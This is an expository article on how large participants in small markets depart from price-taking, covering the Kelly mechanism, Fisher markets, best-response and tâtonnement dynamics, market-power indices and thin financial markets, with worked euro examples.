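# Price-taking in small markets: how large participants influence prices, manipulate them and reduce efficiency

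## Price-taking and the markets used as examples

Price-taking is the assumption that people in a market treat the going price as outside their control and choose the purchase or sale that suits them best at that price. This assumption underlies much of the standard theory of markets, including the result that trade puts goods to an efficient use, but it fits some participants far better than others.

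A shopper buying a carton of eggs can take the price as given. The shop charges the same for each carton whether she buys one or two, so the second carton costs her only its price. Suppose instead that a confectionery company wants about a third of the hazelnuts a region will sell this year. The price is 5,000 euros a tonne if the company buys 30 tonnes and 5,100 euros if it buys 31, because the extra tonne has to come from another buyer who gives it up only when the price rises. The 31st tonne then adds 8,100 euros to the company's bill, 5,100 euros for the tonne itself and 100 euros more for each of the other 30. Economists call the 100 euros the company's price impact, meaning the change in price that one participant causes by buying or selling one more unit.

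If the 31st tonne is worth 7,000 euros to the company, a manager who looks only at the posted price will buy it, but one who works out the full cost will not. The second manager is a price-anticipating participant, meaning one who takes into account how their own choice changes the price.

Price-taking describes how a participant decides, so even a large company that moves the price is a price-taker if it ignores that effect when deciding. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for bidders who do not know the rule that turns bids into shares. The more usual justification for assuming price-taking is that each participant is small relative to the market. Autor (2016), in the MIT lecture notes *General Equilibrium in a Pure Exchange Economy*, concedes that the assumption looks contrived in an economy of two people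 but defends it as realistic in an economy of many.

### Competitive equilibrium and efficiency

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and an allocation (a list of who gets what) where every price-taker gets their favorite bundle among those they can afford, and supply equals demand for every good.

Economists judge the result by Pareto efficiency. An allocation is efficient if no other feasible allocation makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation* (Johari, 2004) shows that when people can also pay one another in money, an allocation is efficient if it achieves the greatest attainable total value. Suppose one person holds a good he values at 40 euros and another person values it at 100. If she pays him 60 for it, both are better off, so the first allocation was not efficient. The same reasoning applies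 to any allocation with less than the greatest total value. The efficiency loss of an outcome is the fraction of that greatest total that is lost.

The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Quint (2014), in *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs*, proves it by contradiction. Suppose some other division of the same goods made one person better off and nobody worse off. That person cannot afford her new bundle at the equilibrium prices, since otherwise she would have bought it. Everybody else's new bundle costs at least as much as the old one, because anyone who could have had something equally good for less would have spent the difference on something better. The new bundles together therefore cost more than the old ones, which is impossible because both sets contain the same goods at the same prices.

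The proof relies on price-taking in the step "otherwise she would have bought it". That step fails for the hazelnut company, which can afford a 31st tonne and would gladly buy it at the posted price, but stops at 30 because buying another would raise the price of the rest. The proof therefore fails when participants reason this way.

The theorem also does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Quint gives the case of two traders who each start with one unit of each of two goods. The first wants the goods only in equal amounts, and the second cares only about whichever good he has more of. No prices make their trades match. The theorem does not address fairness either. Autor explains that the market makes the pie as large as possible, however it is divided; an economy in which one person owns everything can be efficient. Johari cautions about adding up values in money, since a euro means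 more to a poor person than to a rich one.

### Nash equilibrium

When participants anticipate how their choices affect prices, each one's best choice depends on what the others do, and the market becomes a game. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Each participant takes the others' choices as fixed and works out how its own choice will change the price, whereas in a competitive equilibrium it takes the price itself as fixed.

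A Nash equilibrium need not be efficient. Johari cites the standard example, the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which two players each choose sensibly but both end up worse off than they could have been. He also notes that the concept doesn't explain how participants reach the equilibrium, and that it seems to require them to know a great deal about one another. The second problem is less serious than it seems in the markets he studies, because a participant can generally tell from its own bid and the price alone whether its choice is the best one.

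### The Kelly mechanism

The simplest market in which to see the difference has one good and a seller who wants to sell all of it. The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed the scheme in 1997 for sharing a communication network. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, describe it for a single link of capacity C. Each user i pays a bid w_i. The manager of the link charges everyone the same price per unit and sells the whole capacity, and only one price does both:

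p = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n) / C

User i then receives w_i / p units. Under this proportional-share rule, a user who puts in a fifth of the money gets a fifth of the link. Johari and Tsitsiklis note that economists have studied the same rule as a raffle, in which a person's chance of winning equals the fraction of all tickets sold that they bought.

A user's payoff is the money value of the capacity it receives, minus its bid. The theory assumes that each extra unit is worth no more to a user than the unit before it. Price-taking users then raise their bids until the last unit is worth the price p to them. Since everyone who receives capacity values their last unit equally, moving a unit from one user to another cannot raise the total value, so the competitive equilibrium is efficient.

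Much of the scheme's appeal is that each user submits only a single number. The older Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism reaches the efficient allocation even when all users are strategic, because its payments make honest reporting their best strategy. But it needs each user's value for every possible quantity, which Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, regard as impractical for sharing a resource of this kind. They list packet routing, scheduling and blockchain systems among the uses of such allocation rules. Ben Mazziane and colleagues apply the Kelly mechanism to wireless networks, where an infrastructure provider divides bandwidth among virtual operators that serve their own customers.

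The Kelly mechanism has exactly one Nash equilibrium with at least two users who anticipate the price. With one user it has none, because any positive bid wins the whole link and a smaller positive bid is therefore always better.

### Transfer and waste

Take a link with 30 units of capacity and two users. A video service values each unit at 6 euros and a backup service values each unit at 3. The efficient allocation gives everything to the video service, for a total value of 180 euros. Johari solves the two-user case for any pair of values, and his formulas give these results for 6 and 3:

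| | Both take the price as given | Both anticipate the price |
|---|---|---|
| Video service's bid | €180 | €40 |
| Backup service's bid | €0 | €20 |
| Price per unit | €6 | €2 |
| Units to video / backup | 30 / 0 | 20 / 10 |
| Seller's revenue | €180 | €60 |
| Video service's payoff | €0 | €80 |
| Backup service's payoff | €0 | €10 |
| Total value | €180 | €150 |

In the right-hand column the video service pays 2 euros per unit for capacity worth 6 euros per unit to it, but it would not gain by bidding more. Raising its bid from 40 to 41 euros, against the other user's 20, would bring it only about 0.16 of a unit more, worth 98 cents, because the higher bid raises the price of all the capacity it already receives. A price-taker would ignore this effect and keep raising its bid, expecting another euro to buy half a unit, worth 3 euros.

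The seller is 120 euros worse off in the second column. Of that, 90 euros is a transfer to the two users, who together gain at the seller's expense without changing the total. The other 30 euros are wasted because 10 units went to a user who values them at 3 euros each instead of one who values them at 6. Only waste counts as efficiency loss, which here is a sixth of the attainable total. Johari finds that the loss is at most about 17% for any pair of values in this two-user case, and at most 25% for any number of users.

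The distinction matters in judging any large participant, because a seller who loses two thirds of its revenue has a serious grievance, but most of that loss has nothing to do with efficiency. Johari notes that some participants who anticipate their effect on prices can end up worse off than at the competitive equilibrium, since each one's influence works against the others'.

Waste can also take the form of trade that never happens. Vartiainen, in *Decisions and Market*, lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, considers a firm that sets its own price p and sells the quantity x(p) that consumers demand. The most profitable price satisfies

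p + x(p) / x′(p) = marginal cost

where x′(p) is the change in quantity sold when the price rises slightly. Demand falls as the price rises, so the second term is negative and the price ends up above the cost of making one more unit. A customer willing to pay more than that cost but less than the price goes without. The firm's higher profit on the units it does sell is a transfer from its customers, and the missing sales are the waste.

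### The Fisher market

Bidders in the Kelly mechanism keep the money they do not bid. In a Fisher market, named after the economist Irving Fisher, buyers have no reason to keep money, because each buyer i has a fixed budget B_i that *Matching Markets* (2021) defines as having no value outside the market. Several goods are for sale in fixed supply. If the supply of each good is counted as one unit, its price is the total money that buyers spend on it, and a buyer who supplies 30% of that money receives 30% of the good. *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* applies the same rule to computing, where users spread fixed budgets over many machines and receive a share of each.

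How a buyer spends its budget depends on how the goods combine in its utility function, which gives higher numbers to bundles the buyer prefers. Three types of utility function recur in this literature.

- **Linear:** utility is v_1·x_1 + v_2·x_2 + …, where x_j is the amount of good j and v_j its worth per unit, so the goods are perfect substitutes, like two brands of the same fuel.
- **Cobb-Douglas:** utility is the product of the amounts, each raised to a power, with powers that add up to one; a price-taker spends a fixed fraction of the budget on each good whatever the prices.
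- **Leontief:** utility is the smallest of the ratios x_j / v_j, so the goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like the flour and yeast in a loaf.

Cobb-Douglas buyers make the easiest example. Suppose one buyer has 60 euros and divides it equally between two goods, while a second has 40 euros and spends a quarter of it on the first good and three quarters on the second. Spending on the first good is 30 + 10 = 40 euros and on the second 30 + 30 = 60 euros, and these totals are the prices. The first buyer gets three quarters of the first good and half of the second, and the second buyer gets the rest. Each buyer spends what a price-taker with the same tastes would spend, and both goods sell out, so this is a competitive equilibrium.

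The prices add up to 100 euros, the sum of the budgets, however the buyers divide their money, as long as they spend all of it. A large buyer in a Fisher market therefore cannot reduce the sellers' total earnings. It can only move money from one good to another, which makes the first cheaper and the second more expensive, and any gain comes from other buyers or from the sellers of a particular good. With a single good, it cannot do this, and each buyer gets a share proportional to its budget. Waste is also harder to measure here, because leftover money is of no use to the buyers and their utilities cannot be added up in euros. Pareto efficiency still applies, so a division of the goods is wasteful if some exchange between two buyers would help one without hurting the other.

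### Half the market, a tenth or a hundredth

In the Kelly mechanism, a participant's share is the fraction of all bids that come from that user, and in a Fisher market it is the buyer's budget as a fraction of all budgets. The video service held two thirds of its market, so it could not be expected to ignore its effect on the price. The shopper buying eggs has a negligible share. Many real markets lie between these extremes, and the same industry can fall at either end. Johari observes that communication networks have enormous numbers of users, but that if capacity is sold only in bulk, a few service providers may be the only bidders. Similarly, only a few firms typically compete at any one point of a regional electricity grid.

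Regulators have long used rules of thumb to judge market power. Johari cites the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which the US Department of Justice used to measure concentration. In 2004 a figure above 1,800 counted as a sign of significant market power. Two firms with 50% each score 5,000, ten firms with 10% each score 1,000, and a hundred firms with 1% each score 100, so only the first market exceeds the threshold. But the index measures only concentration, and economists expect a participant's effect to fade gradually as its share shrinks, with no threshold at which it stops. How a participant with a 50%, 10% or 1% share affects prices, the division of the gains and total value depends on what participants of each size find it worthwhile to do.

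## How price-taking best-response dynamics move and where they stop

The definition of competitive equilibrium leaves open how a market gets there. One simple account is best-response dynamics, in which participants adjust in rounds. Each switches to whatever choice is best under current conditions, then does so again once everybody else has moved. Whether participants take the price as given or anticipate their own effect on it affects whether the process stops and where.

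### One round in the Kelly mechanism

Suppose the current price on a link of capacity C is p per unit. Write U(d) for the money value that a user puts on d units, and U′(d) for the marginal value, meaning what one more unit is worth to a user who already has d. At the current price a bid of w buys w/p units, so a price-taking user chooses the w that makes

U(w/p) − w

as large as possible. The user therefore plans to buy until the marginal value has come down to p, and bids what that much capacity costs. A user whose very first unit is worth less than p bids nothing. The manager of the link adds up the new bids, divides by C and announces the result as the new price. Then the next round begins.

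Users often don't get the capacity they planned to buy. If the old price was low, their bids would buy more than C units at that price. The manager has only C units to allocate, so the new price is higher than the users expected. The process stops when the new price equals the old one. Each user then receives exactly the capacity they planned to buy, so this point is a competitive equilibrium.

### Why the resting point is efficient

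At a resting point, every user with some capacity has a marginal value of exactly p, every user with none values a first unit at p or less, and the whole link is in use. No redivision of the link can therefore raise the total value. Any redivision takes as many units from some users as it gives to others. Because marginal values fall as a user gets more capacity, each unit gained is worth at most p to the user who receives it, and each unit lost was worth at least p to the user who gave it up.

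Johari and Tsitsiklis prove the same result with Lagrange multipliers and also show that exactly one resting price exists. If there were two, every user with capacity at the higher price would hold more at the lower one, so total demand could not equal the link's capacity at both. Johari, Shie Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that the outcome is also efficient when carrying more traffic costs the network more, if that cost is subtracted from total value.

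The argument holds for any number of users, including the two in the earlier example of the video and backup services, and even for one. But the number of users affects whether they have any reason to take the price as given. The video service had a payoff of zero when both users took the price as given and 80 euros when both anticipated their effect on it. The efficiency problem in small markets therefore arises because price-taking is not in a large participant's interest.

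### Prices that alternate forever

Price-takers may also never reach the resting point, whatever their size. Suppose the capacity is 1 and each user values d units at 2a√d, where a differs from user to user. At price p, each user plans to buy the amount at which the marginal value, a/√d, equals p. That amount is a²/p² units, so the user bids a²/p. If A is the sum of all the a², the bids add up to A/p, which is the new price. One round later the price is A divided by A/p, which is p again, so the price keeps alternating between p and A/p.

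With two users whose values of a are 3 and 4, A is 25 and the resting price is 5 euros. If the price starts at 2 euros, the users bid 4.50 and 8 euros, which moves the price to 12.50. They then bid 0.72 and 1.28 euros, and the price returns to 2. A thousand small users with the same A would produce the same sequence of prices.

The payments swing, but the users get the right shares of the capacity throughout, 36% for one and 64% for the other, because a change in the price scales both bids by the same factor. If the users differed in how strongly they react to prices, the shares would be wrong as well.

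Whether the price swings die out depends on how strongly users react to price. If a 1% fall in the price makes every user plan for about ε% more capacity, each round multiplies the gap between the price and its resting level, measured in logarithms, by 1 − ε. With square-root values, ε = 2 and the factor is −1, so the price keeps alternating between two levels. With logarithmic values, ε = 1 and the price settles in one round. With ε = 3, the gap doubles and changes sign each round. Linear values are an extreme case, in which the video service wants unlimited capacity at any price below 6 euros and none above it.

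### Damping

The obvious remedy is to move only part of the way. If each user in the square-root example bids the average of its last bid and its best bid at the current price, the new price is the average of p and 25/p. Starting from 2 euros, the price goes to 7.25, 5.35, 5.01 and then 5.00. (This is also a very old way of computing square roots by hand.)

*A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (2026) tests this kind of averaging in simulations of electric-car users choosing where to charge, with random disturbances. Among weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the new choice, the error fell fastest with 0.2, because more weight on the old choice smooths out the noise. The best weight depends on the market, and without noise a small weight on the new choice mostly slows the process.

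Communication networks adjust sending rates gradually for the same reason. In a common scheme, a sender raises its rate in small fixed steps and cuts it by a proportion when the network signals congestion. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) generalised such schemes to large networks and showed that they are stable around the system optimum. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in only one direction as the system runs, which rules out endless cycling. Here that quantity is the overall objective that the network implicitly maximises.

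### Tâtonnement

Instead of damping the bids, a market can adjust the price directly. The French economist Léon Walras proposed in 1874 that the price of a good rises when buyers want more than there is and falls when they want less, a process he called tâtonnement, French for groping. Goktas, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2021), in *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria*, write it as

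new price = old price + G(demand − supply)

where G is any increasing function. Buyers remain price-takers throughout and report what they would buy at the current prices.

The size of the price steps also affects whether the price settles. In the square-root example, users want 6.25 units at a price of 2 euros, and only one unit is for sale. If the manager raises the price by k euros for each unit of excess demand, then close to the resting price each round multiplies the remaining gap between the two prices by about 1 − 0.4k. With k = 1, 60% of the gap is left after each round, and with k = 2.5 almost none is. If k is above 5, the gap grows.

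With several goods, changing one price shifts demand for the others, and Walras could only conjecture that the process would converge. Kenneth Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz later proved that it does when prices move continuously and the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that raising one good's price never lowers demand for the others.

In a Fisher market, the condition keeps the price furthest above equilibrium, in percentage terms, from rising and the price furthest below from falling. Suppose the highest is 20% above its equilibrium level. If all prices were 20% too high, buyers with fixed budgets could afford less, and they would want no more of this good than is for sale, as long as poorer buyers never want more of a good. The other prices are at most 20% too high, and cheaper substitutes can only draw buyers away from this good. Demand for it therefore does not exceed supply,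 so its price will not rise. The same reasoning in reverse applies to the price furthest below equilibrium.

Herbert Scarf then constructed an economy in which tâtonnement never converges, which ruled out a general proof of convergence. Tâtonnement behaves better in Fisher markets. Goktas and colleagues show that, when buyers' utility scales in proportion to their bundle, excess demand points downhill on a function that is lowest at the equilibrium prices. Tâtonnement is then a form of gradient descent, which minimises a function by repeated steps downhill, and it can converge even when goods are complements.

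Much of the research on convergence speed concerns utilities with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), whose parameter ρ runs from 1 for perfect substitutes, through 0 for Cobb-Douglas, towards minus infinity for Leontief goods. According to the survey in *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium* (Chen, Jiang and So, 2025), versions of tâtonnement close a constant fraction of the gap to equilibrium each round for ρ below 1, except in the Leontief limit, where convergence is slower. *Market Dynamics of Best-Response with Lookahead* (2016) proves a similar result for simultaneous best-response updates of prices when ρ is above 0.

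With linear utilities, tâtonnement may never settle at equilibrium prices. Suppose one buyer has 100 euros and values two goods equally, so the equilibrium price of each is 50 euros. If one good is even a cent cheaper, she spends everything on it. Its price then rises and the other's falls until the other good is cheaper, and she switches. Smaller steps keep the prices closer to 50 euros, but they still don't settle. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a method that adjusts prices in response to a forecast of excess supply instead of its current level. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, tâtonnement needs about 10,000 rounds to reach an error of one in ten thousand, while their method needs about 100. Once prices are close enough, a further calculation gives the exact equilibrium prices, so the procedure ends after finitely many steps.

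All of this assumes that somebody announces a common price. *Decentralized Dynamics in Trading Networks* (Finster, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) examines markets for indivisible bilateral contracts with and without such a price. In its central version, a randomly chosen participant reports which contracts it wants at current prices. The price of each contract it turns down then moves one step, down if the participant is the buyer and up if it is the seller. Prices get close to competitive levels whenever an equilibrium exists, and they converge exactly if the steps shrink suitably.

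In the decentralised version, neighbours negotiate with each other, matching the offers they accept and worsening the ones they reject. Offers again come close to competitive prices, but the negotiations can keep cycling near those prices, so the right trades may not take place. The resulting loss of value persists however small the steps are.

### Proportional response

Proportional response, which Fang Wu and Li Zhang introduced in 2007, avoids tâtonnement's need for a step size that suits the market. In a Fisher market, each round works as follows.

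1. Each buyer divides its budget among the goods in any way that puts some money on every good.
2. Each good goes to the buyers in proportion to their spending on it.
3. Each buyer splits next round's budget in proportion to the utility that each good gave it in this round.

Two buyers, for example, have 50 euros each to spend on two goods. The first values all of good 1 at 3 and all of good 2 at 1, and the second values them at 1 and 2. Both start by spending 25 euros on each good, so they get half of each. The first buyer gets a value of 1.5 from good 1 and 0.5 from good 2, so it next splits its budget in the same ratio, spending 37.50 and 12.50 euros. Over the next two rounds its spending on good 1 rises to 44.20 and then 47.66 euros, approaching 50. The second buyer shifts its spending towards good 2 in the same way. In equilibrium each buys only the good it values more.

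The rule works because each round multiplies a buyer's spending on a good by the ratio of what that good yields per euro to what the buyer's budget yields per euro on average. Spending stops changing only when the two are equal, which is how a price-taker with linear utility would want to spend. Spending on a good that yields more per euro than average rises each round, but only if it starts above zero, so every buyer must start with a positive bid on every good. Cobb-Douglas buyers reach their equilibrium spending after one round.

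Until recently the convergence proofs covered linear and CES utilities. Cheung, Cole and Tao (2025), in *Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets*, extend the rule by having each buyer divide its budget in proportion to the amount of each good received times its marginal utility. This is how the buyer would spend its budget at prices that made last round's bundle its ideal purchase. They prove that prices and allocations converge in Fisher markets with gross substitutes, and that the gap between the average price over T rounds and the equilibrium price is at most proportional to 1/T. In exchange economies, where people earn their money by selling goods, they prove that allocations converge for a "lazy" version in which participants spend only a fixed fraction of their savings each round.

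Other papers relate proportional response to best response. *Fully Distributed Tâtonnement for Chores Markets* (2026) recounts that the rule is equivalent to mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent, on a function with its minimum at the equilibrium. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) translates the rule into a corresponding market for public goods, where it becomes an ordinary best response in spending. *Asynchronous Proportional Response Dynamics in Markets with Adversarial Scheduling* (2023) constructs a game with special payoffs for a linear Fisher market and proves that best responses in this game, one buyer at a time, lead to the market equilibrium. Those payoffs are not the buyers' own utilities, and a buyer who maximised its real utility against the others' bids would not end up at that equilibrium.

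### When participants anticipate the price

Return to the link with 30 units, worth 180 euros in total to the video service and 90 to the backup service. A price-anticipating user with a linear value, who puts V on the whole link and faces a bid of B from the other user, does best to bid

√(V × B) − B

Starting from 30 euros each, the video service bids 43.5, 40.9, 39.5 and then 39.9 euros, while the backup service bids 22.0, 19.1, 19.8 and then 20.1. The process is stable, but the bids approach 40 and 20, the wasteful Nash equilibrium of the earlier example.

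It is not always stable. In *Learning in Markets*, Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021) study firms selling a good on which customers spend a fixed total, so each firm's revenue depends only on its share of output. If that total is 1, a firm that produces x at unit cost α makes a profit equal to its share of output minus αx. A Kelly bidder with a linear value faces the same problem, with a low cost corresponding to a high value.

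For two firms, they show that best responses spiral in to the equilibrium if the ratio of the two costs is below 3 + 2√2, about 5.83, and spiral out if it is higher. With a ratio of r, each round multiplies a small gap from the equilibrium by |r − 1|/(2√r), which is 0.35 for the ratio of 2 in the example above. If the video service valued capacity at 18 euros a unit and the backup service valued it at 3, the ratio would be 6 and the bids would not settle. The proof uses a linear approximation close to the equilibrium, so it does not describe where the outward spirals end up. In simulations they turn into cycles.

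Their best-known result concerns gradient ascent, a more cautious-looking rule under which each firm changes its output by a fixed multiple η of the slope of its profit. Two identical firms with a unit cost of 1 that start with the same output x both move to

x + η × (1/(4x) − 1)

and the resting point is 0.25. With η = 0.8 and a start at 0.24, output runs 0.27, 0.21, 0.38, 0.11, 1.19, 0.56, 0.12, 1.03. A start at 0.241 gives 1.39 in place of the last figure. Cheung and colleagues prove that from η = 0.75 the process is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke: there are uncountably many starting points whose paths keep coming arbitrarily close to one another and separating again. Nobody who observes output with limited precision can then predict it far ahead.

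They also stress that the η at which chaos is certain falls roughly as 1/n for n firms. Each firm's equilibrium output falls at the same rate, though, so the steps at that threshold stay just as large relative to output. Two firms with η below 0.5 settle at the resting point if they start near it. The authors grant that smaller steps should bring stability, but they doubt that firms in a decentralised market would keep to them.

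Other results point towards stability even when participants anticipate the price. Ben Mazziane and colleagues prove that best responses by Kelly bidders with logarithmic values converge to the Nash equilibrium, closing at least a constant fraction of the gap each round. Two gradient-based rules also converge when each bidder tunes its step size to its own situation. In the researchers' simulations, convergence could fail when bidders used different rules, but average payoffs stayed close to those at the equilibrium. *Walrasian Dynamics in Multi-unit Markets* (2017) proves that buyers of identical units who start by reporting their true values, and then keep switching to their best reports, always reach a Nash equilibrium, with the price falling at every step.

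Against the chaos of gradient ascent Cheung and colleagues set a version of proportional response for firms that can keep their money. Each firm invests what its output was worth to it in the last round, or its whole capital if that is less, and divides it among the goods in proportion to what each returned. They prove that this converges to the market equilibrium from any positive start. On the link, a user with enough money simply bids the value of the capacity it last received:

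| Round | Bids under proportional response (video / backup) | Total value | Bids under price-anticipating best response (video / backup) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €30 / €30 | €135 | €30 / €30 | €135 |
| 1 | €90 / €45 | €150 | €43.5 / €22.0 | €150 |
| 2 | €120 / €30 | €162 | €40.9 / €19.1 | €151 |
| 3 | €144 / €18 | €170 | €39.5 / €19.8 | €150 |
| 4 | €160 / €10 | €175 | €39.9 / €20.1 | €150 |
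| Limit | €180 / €0 | €180 | €40 / €20 | €150 |

Proportional response delivers all the attainable value, but it leaves the video service with a payoff of zero, so the service has good reason to abandon it. Cheung and colleagues show that the gain a firm can make by abandoning the rule is small only when its budget is small relative to the equilibrium prices.

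## How a participant's size becomes influence over the price

The calculation that stopped the hazelnut company at 30 tonnes applies to any buyer. One who already takes x units at a price of p pays p for the next unit, plus the price impact, λ, on each of the other x. It is therefore worth buying until

marginal value = p + x × λ

A price-taker leaves out the second term.

For the company, with 30 tonnes at 5,000 euros each and a price impact of 100 euros, the right-hand side is 8,000 euros. (The earlier figure of 8,100 also counted the price rise on the 31st tonne, a difference that disappears when units are small.) A bakery that buys 3 tonnes in the same market has the same price impact, but it pays the increase on only 3 tonnes. An extra tonne therefore costs the bakery about 5,300 euros, of which 300 comes from the price increase, compared with 3,000 for the company.

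In *Dynamic Thin Markets*, Rostek and Weretka (2015) apply the same condition to financial traders, who may buy or sell. For a seller, x is negative, so a seller who anticipates their effect on the price stops selling while the price is still above what the last unit is worth to them.

### Shares in the Kelly mechanism

In the Kelly mechanism, price impact follows from the user's share of the link. Hold the other users' bids fixed at a total of B. If the user takes d of the C units, the others pay B for the remaining C − d, so the price is B/(C − d). Each further unit the user takes leaves the others with less for the same money and raises the price by p/(C − d). The rule becomes

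marginal value = p + d × p/(C − d) = p/(1 − s)

where s = d/C is the user's share. Johari and Tsitsiklis derive the same condition directly from the user's payoff. In the earlier example, the video service holds 20 of the 30 units at a price of 2 euros, so its price impact is 20 cents a unit. An extra unit costs it 2 euros plus 20 times 20 cents, or 6 euros, which is exactly what the unit is worth to it.

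| Share of the market | Cost of one more unit when the posted price is €1 | Excess over the posted price |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €1.01 | 1% |
| 5% | €1.05 | 5% |
| 10% | €1.11 | 11% |
| 20% | €1.25 | 25% |
| 33% | €1.50 | 50% |
| 50% | €2.00 | 100% |
| 67% | €3.00 | 200% |
| 90% | €10.00 | 900% |

For small shares, the excess is about equal to the share, and price-taking is a good approximation. At a 50% share, the last unit costs twice the posted price.

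Johari and Tsitsiklis also prove that the Nash equilibrium is the outcome price-takers would reach if each user's marginal value were reduced by a fraction equal to its share of the link. They credit this result to Hajek and Gopalakrishnan. The video service, with two thirds of the link, values a unit at 6 euros but acts like a price-taker who values it at 2. The backup service, with one third, values a unit at 3 euros and also acts as if it were worth 2. The largest users therefore reduce their demand the most, and some capacity shifts to smaller users even when they value it less.

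### The Lerner index

Sellers who anticipate the price follow the rule given earlier for a firm that sets its own price. With λ now standing for the fall in price from selling one more unit, that rule reads marginal cost = p − x × λ, and dividing by the price gives

(p − marginal cost) / p = x × λ / p

The left-hand side is the Lerner index, the markup as a fraction of the price. The economist Abba Lerner proposed it in 1934 as a measure of monopoly power. It is zero for a price-taker and 0.25 for a firm that charges 4 euros for something that costs 3 euros to make.

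For a monopolist the index equals 1/ε, where ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If several firms choose how much to produce, and each expects the others to keep their output fixed, the index for a firm with share s equals s/ε. With ε = 2, a firm with half the market has an index of 25%, one with a tenth has 5%, and one with a hundredth has 0.5%. With ε = 1, customers spend the same total whatever the price, and the index equals the firm's share. A firm with half the sales then charges twice its marginal cost, the same factor of two as in the table for buyers.

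The average Lerner index across firms, weighted by their shares, is the Herfindahl index (the sum of the squared shares) divided by ε. If rivals keep their output fixed, a Herfindahl index of 1,800 therefore goes with an average markup of 18% of the price when ε = 1 and 9% when ε = 2.

### How readily the others respond

Firms with the same market share can have different influence over the price. When a firm holds back a unit, the price rises until customers do without it or a rival makes it. Suppose a firm sells 20 of the 100 units in a market at 40 euros each, and customers buy one unit less for each euro the price rises. If rivals have spare capacity and produce 9 more units for each extra euro, holding back one unit raises the price by only 10 cents. If they are already producing all they can, it raises the price by a full euro. The firm's Lerner index is 5% in the first case and 50%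 in the second, though its share is 20% in both. Electricity regulators pay special attention to pivotal suppliers, those whose plant the system needs even when every rival runs at full capacity.

*Endogenous Market Power* (Weretka 2005) builds this response into a general theory. Each trader expects that if it trades more or less than its equilibrium quantity, the price will change just enough for the others to absorb the difference. Its price impact therefore depends on how sharply the others' marginal values or costs change with quantity. A firm whose rivals can expand at nearly constant marginal cost has almost no influence, so Weretka concludes that an industry with few firms and a very high Herfindahl index may still be fairly competitive.

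The standard models of markets with few firms give different answers about this because they hold different things fixed. Weretka points out that their predictions run from the competitive price to the monopoly price, depending on whether firms choose prices, quantities or whole supply schedules. The table's figures for the 30-unit link likewise depend on an assumption, that the backup service keeps its bid at 20 euros whatever the video service does. If the backup service gave up its units as soon as the price passed the 3 euros each is worth to it, the video service could have the whole link for about 90 euros and nothing would be wasted. Fixed bids are a reasonable assumption when everyone bids once without seeing the other bids, but a poor one when participants can revise their bids before the trade is final.

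Tastes matter too. Julien and Tricou (2006), in *A note on price-taking and price-making behaviours in pure exchange economies*, study an economy with two goods in which one group of people owns all of the first good and another group owns all of the second. Everybody has the same Cobb-Douglas utility, with a weight of α on the first good and 1 − α on the second. When m equal owners of the first good anticipate the price, each sells a fraction

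(m − 1) / (m − 1 + α)

of what a price-taker would sell. Two owners with α = 0.9 sell only 53% as much as price-takers, but with α = 0.1 they sell 91% as much, although each owns half the supply in both cases. The buyers spend a fixed total on the good, so an owner who holds back loses part of that money and keeps something he hardly wants.

Julien and Tricou conclude that strategic behaviour approaches competitive behaviour when tastes are strongly unbalanced, but this applies only to the owners of the good that people care little about. As α falls towards zero, two owners of the other good cut their sales to half the price-taking level.

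When the two sides are evenly matched, participants' influence over the price may leave it unchanged. With two owners on each side and α = 0.5, everyone sells a third less than a price-taker would, but the price is the same as in the competitive equilibrium.

### Thin markets

In *Thin Markets*, Rostek and Weretka (2008) define a thin market as one with few offers to buy or sell, so that each investor's trades are large relative to the market. They report that institutional investors such as pension funds and mutual funds accounted for more than 70% of daily trading on the New York Stock Exchange. A typical institutional order, if traded all at once, would have made up more than 60% of a day's volume in the stock.

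Other large investors absorb most of a large order. How much they will absorb depends on the price impact they expect to have themselves, so the price impacts of all large investors have to be worked out together. If large investors traded mainly with small price-takers, their price impact would depend only on how the small traders respond.

*Dynamic Thin Markets* models n identical traders who submit complete demand schedules, which state how much they would buy or sell at every price. Each additional unit a trader holds is worth c less to them than the one before, because it adds risk.

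1. A trader who expects a price impact of λ follows the rule at the start of this section, and so buys 1/(c + λ) fewer units for each euro on the price.
2. The other n − 1 traders together give up (n − 1)/(c + λ) units for each euro, so buying one more unit raises the price by (c + λ)/(n − 1).
3. In equilibrium this must equal the λ that everybody expected, which gives λ = c/(n − 2).

Suppose each of three traders first treats the other two as price-takers. Each trader's price impact is then c/2. Traders who expect this impact respond less to the price, which raises everyone's impact to 3c/4. Repeating this step raises it to 7c/8 and eventually to c, double the initial impact. With ten traders, the same process raises price impact by only an eighth. With two traders there is no equilibrium, because each one's impact would have to exceed the other's by c. Rostek and Weretka suggest treating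 this case as infinite price impact and no trade.

Each trader trades (n − 2)/(n − 1) of what a price-taker would, which is half with three traders, 89% with ten and about 99% with a hundred. This fraction doesn't depend on c, because if traders mind risk more, they gain more from sharing it but their price impact also rises, and the two effects cancel. Even investors who are almost indifferent to risk therefore trade less than price-takers would.

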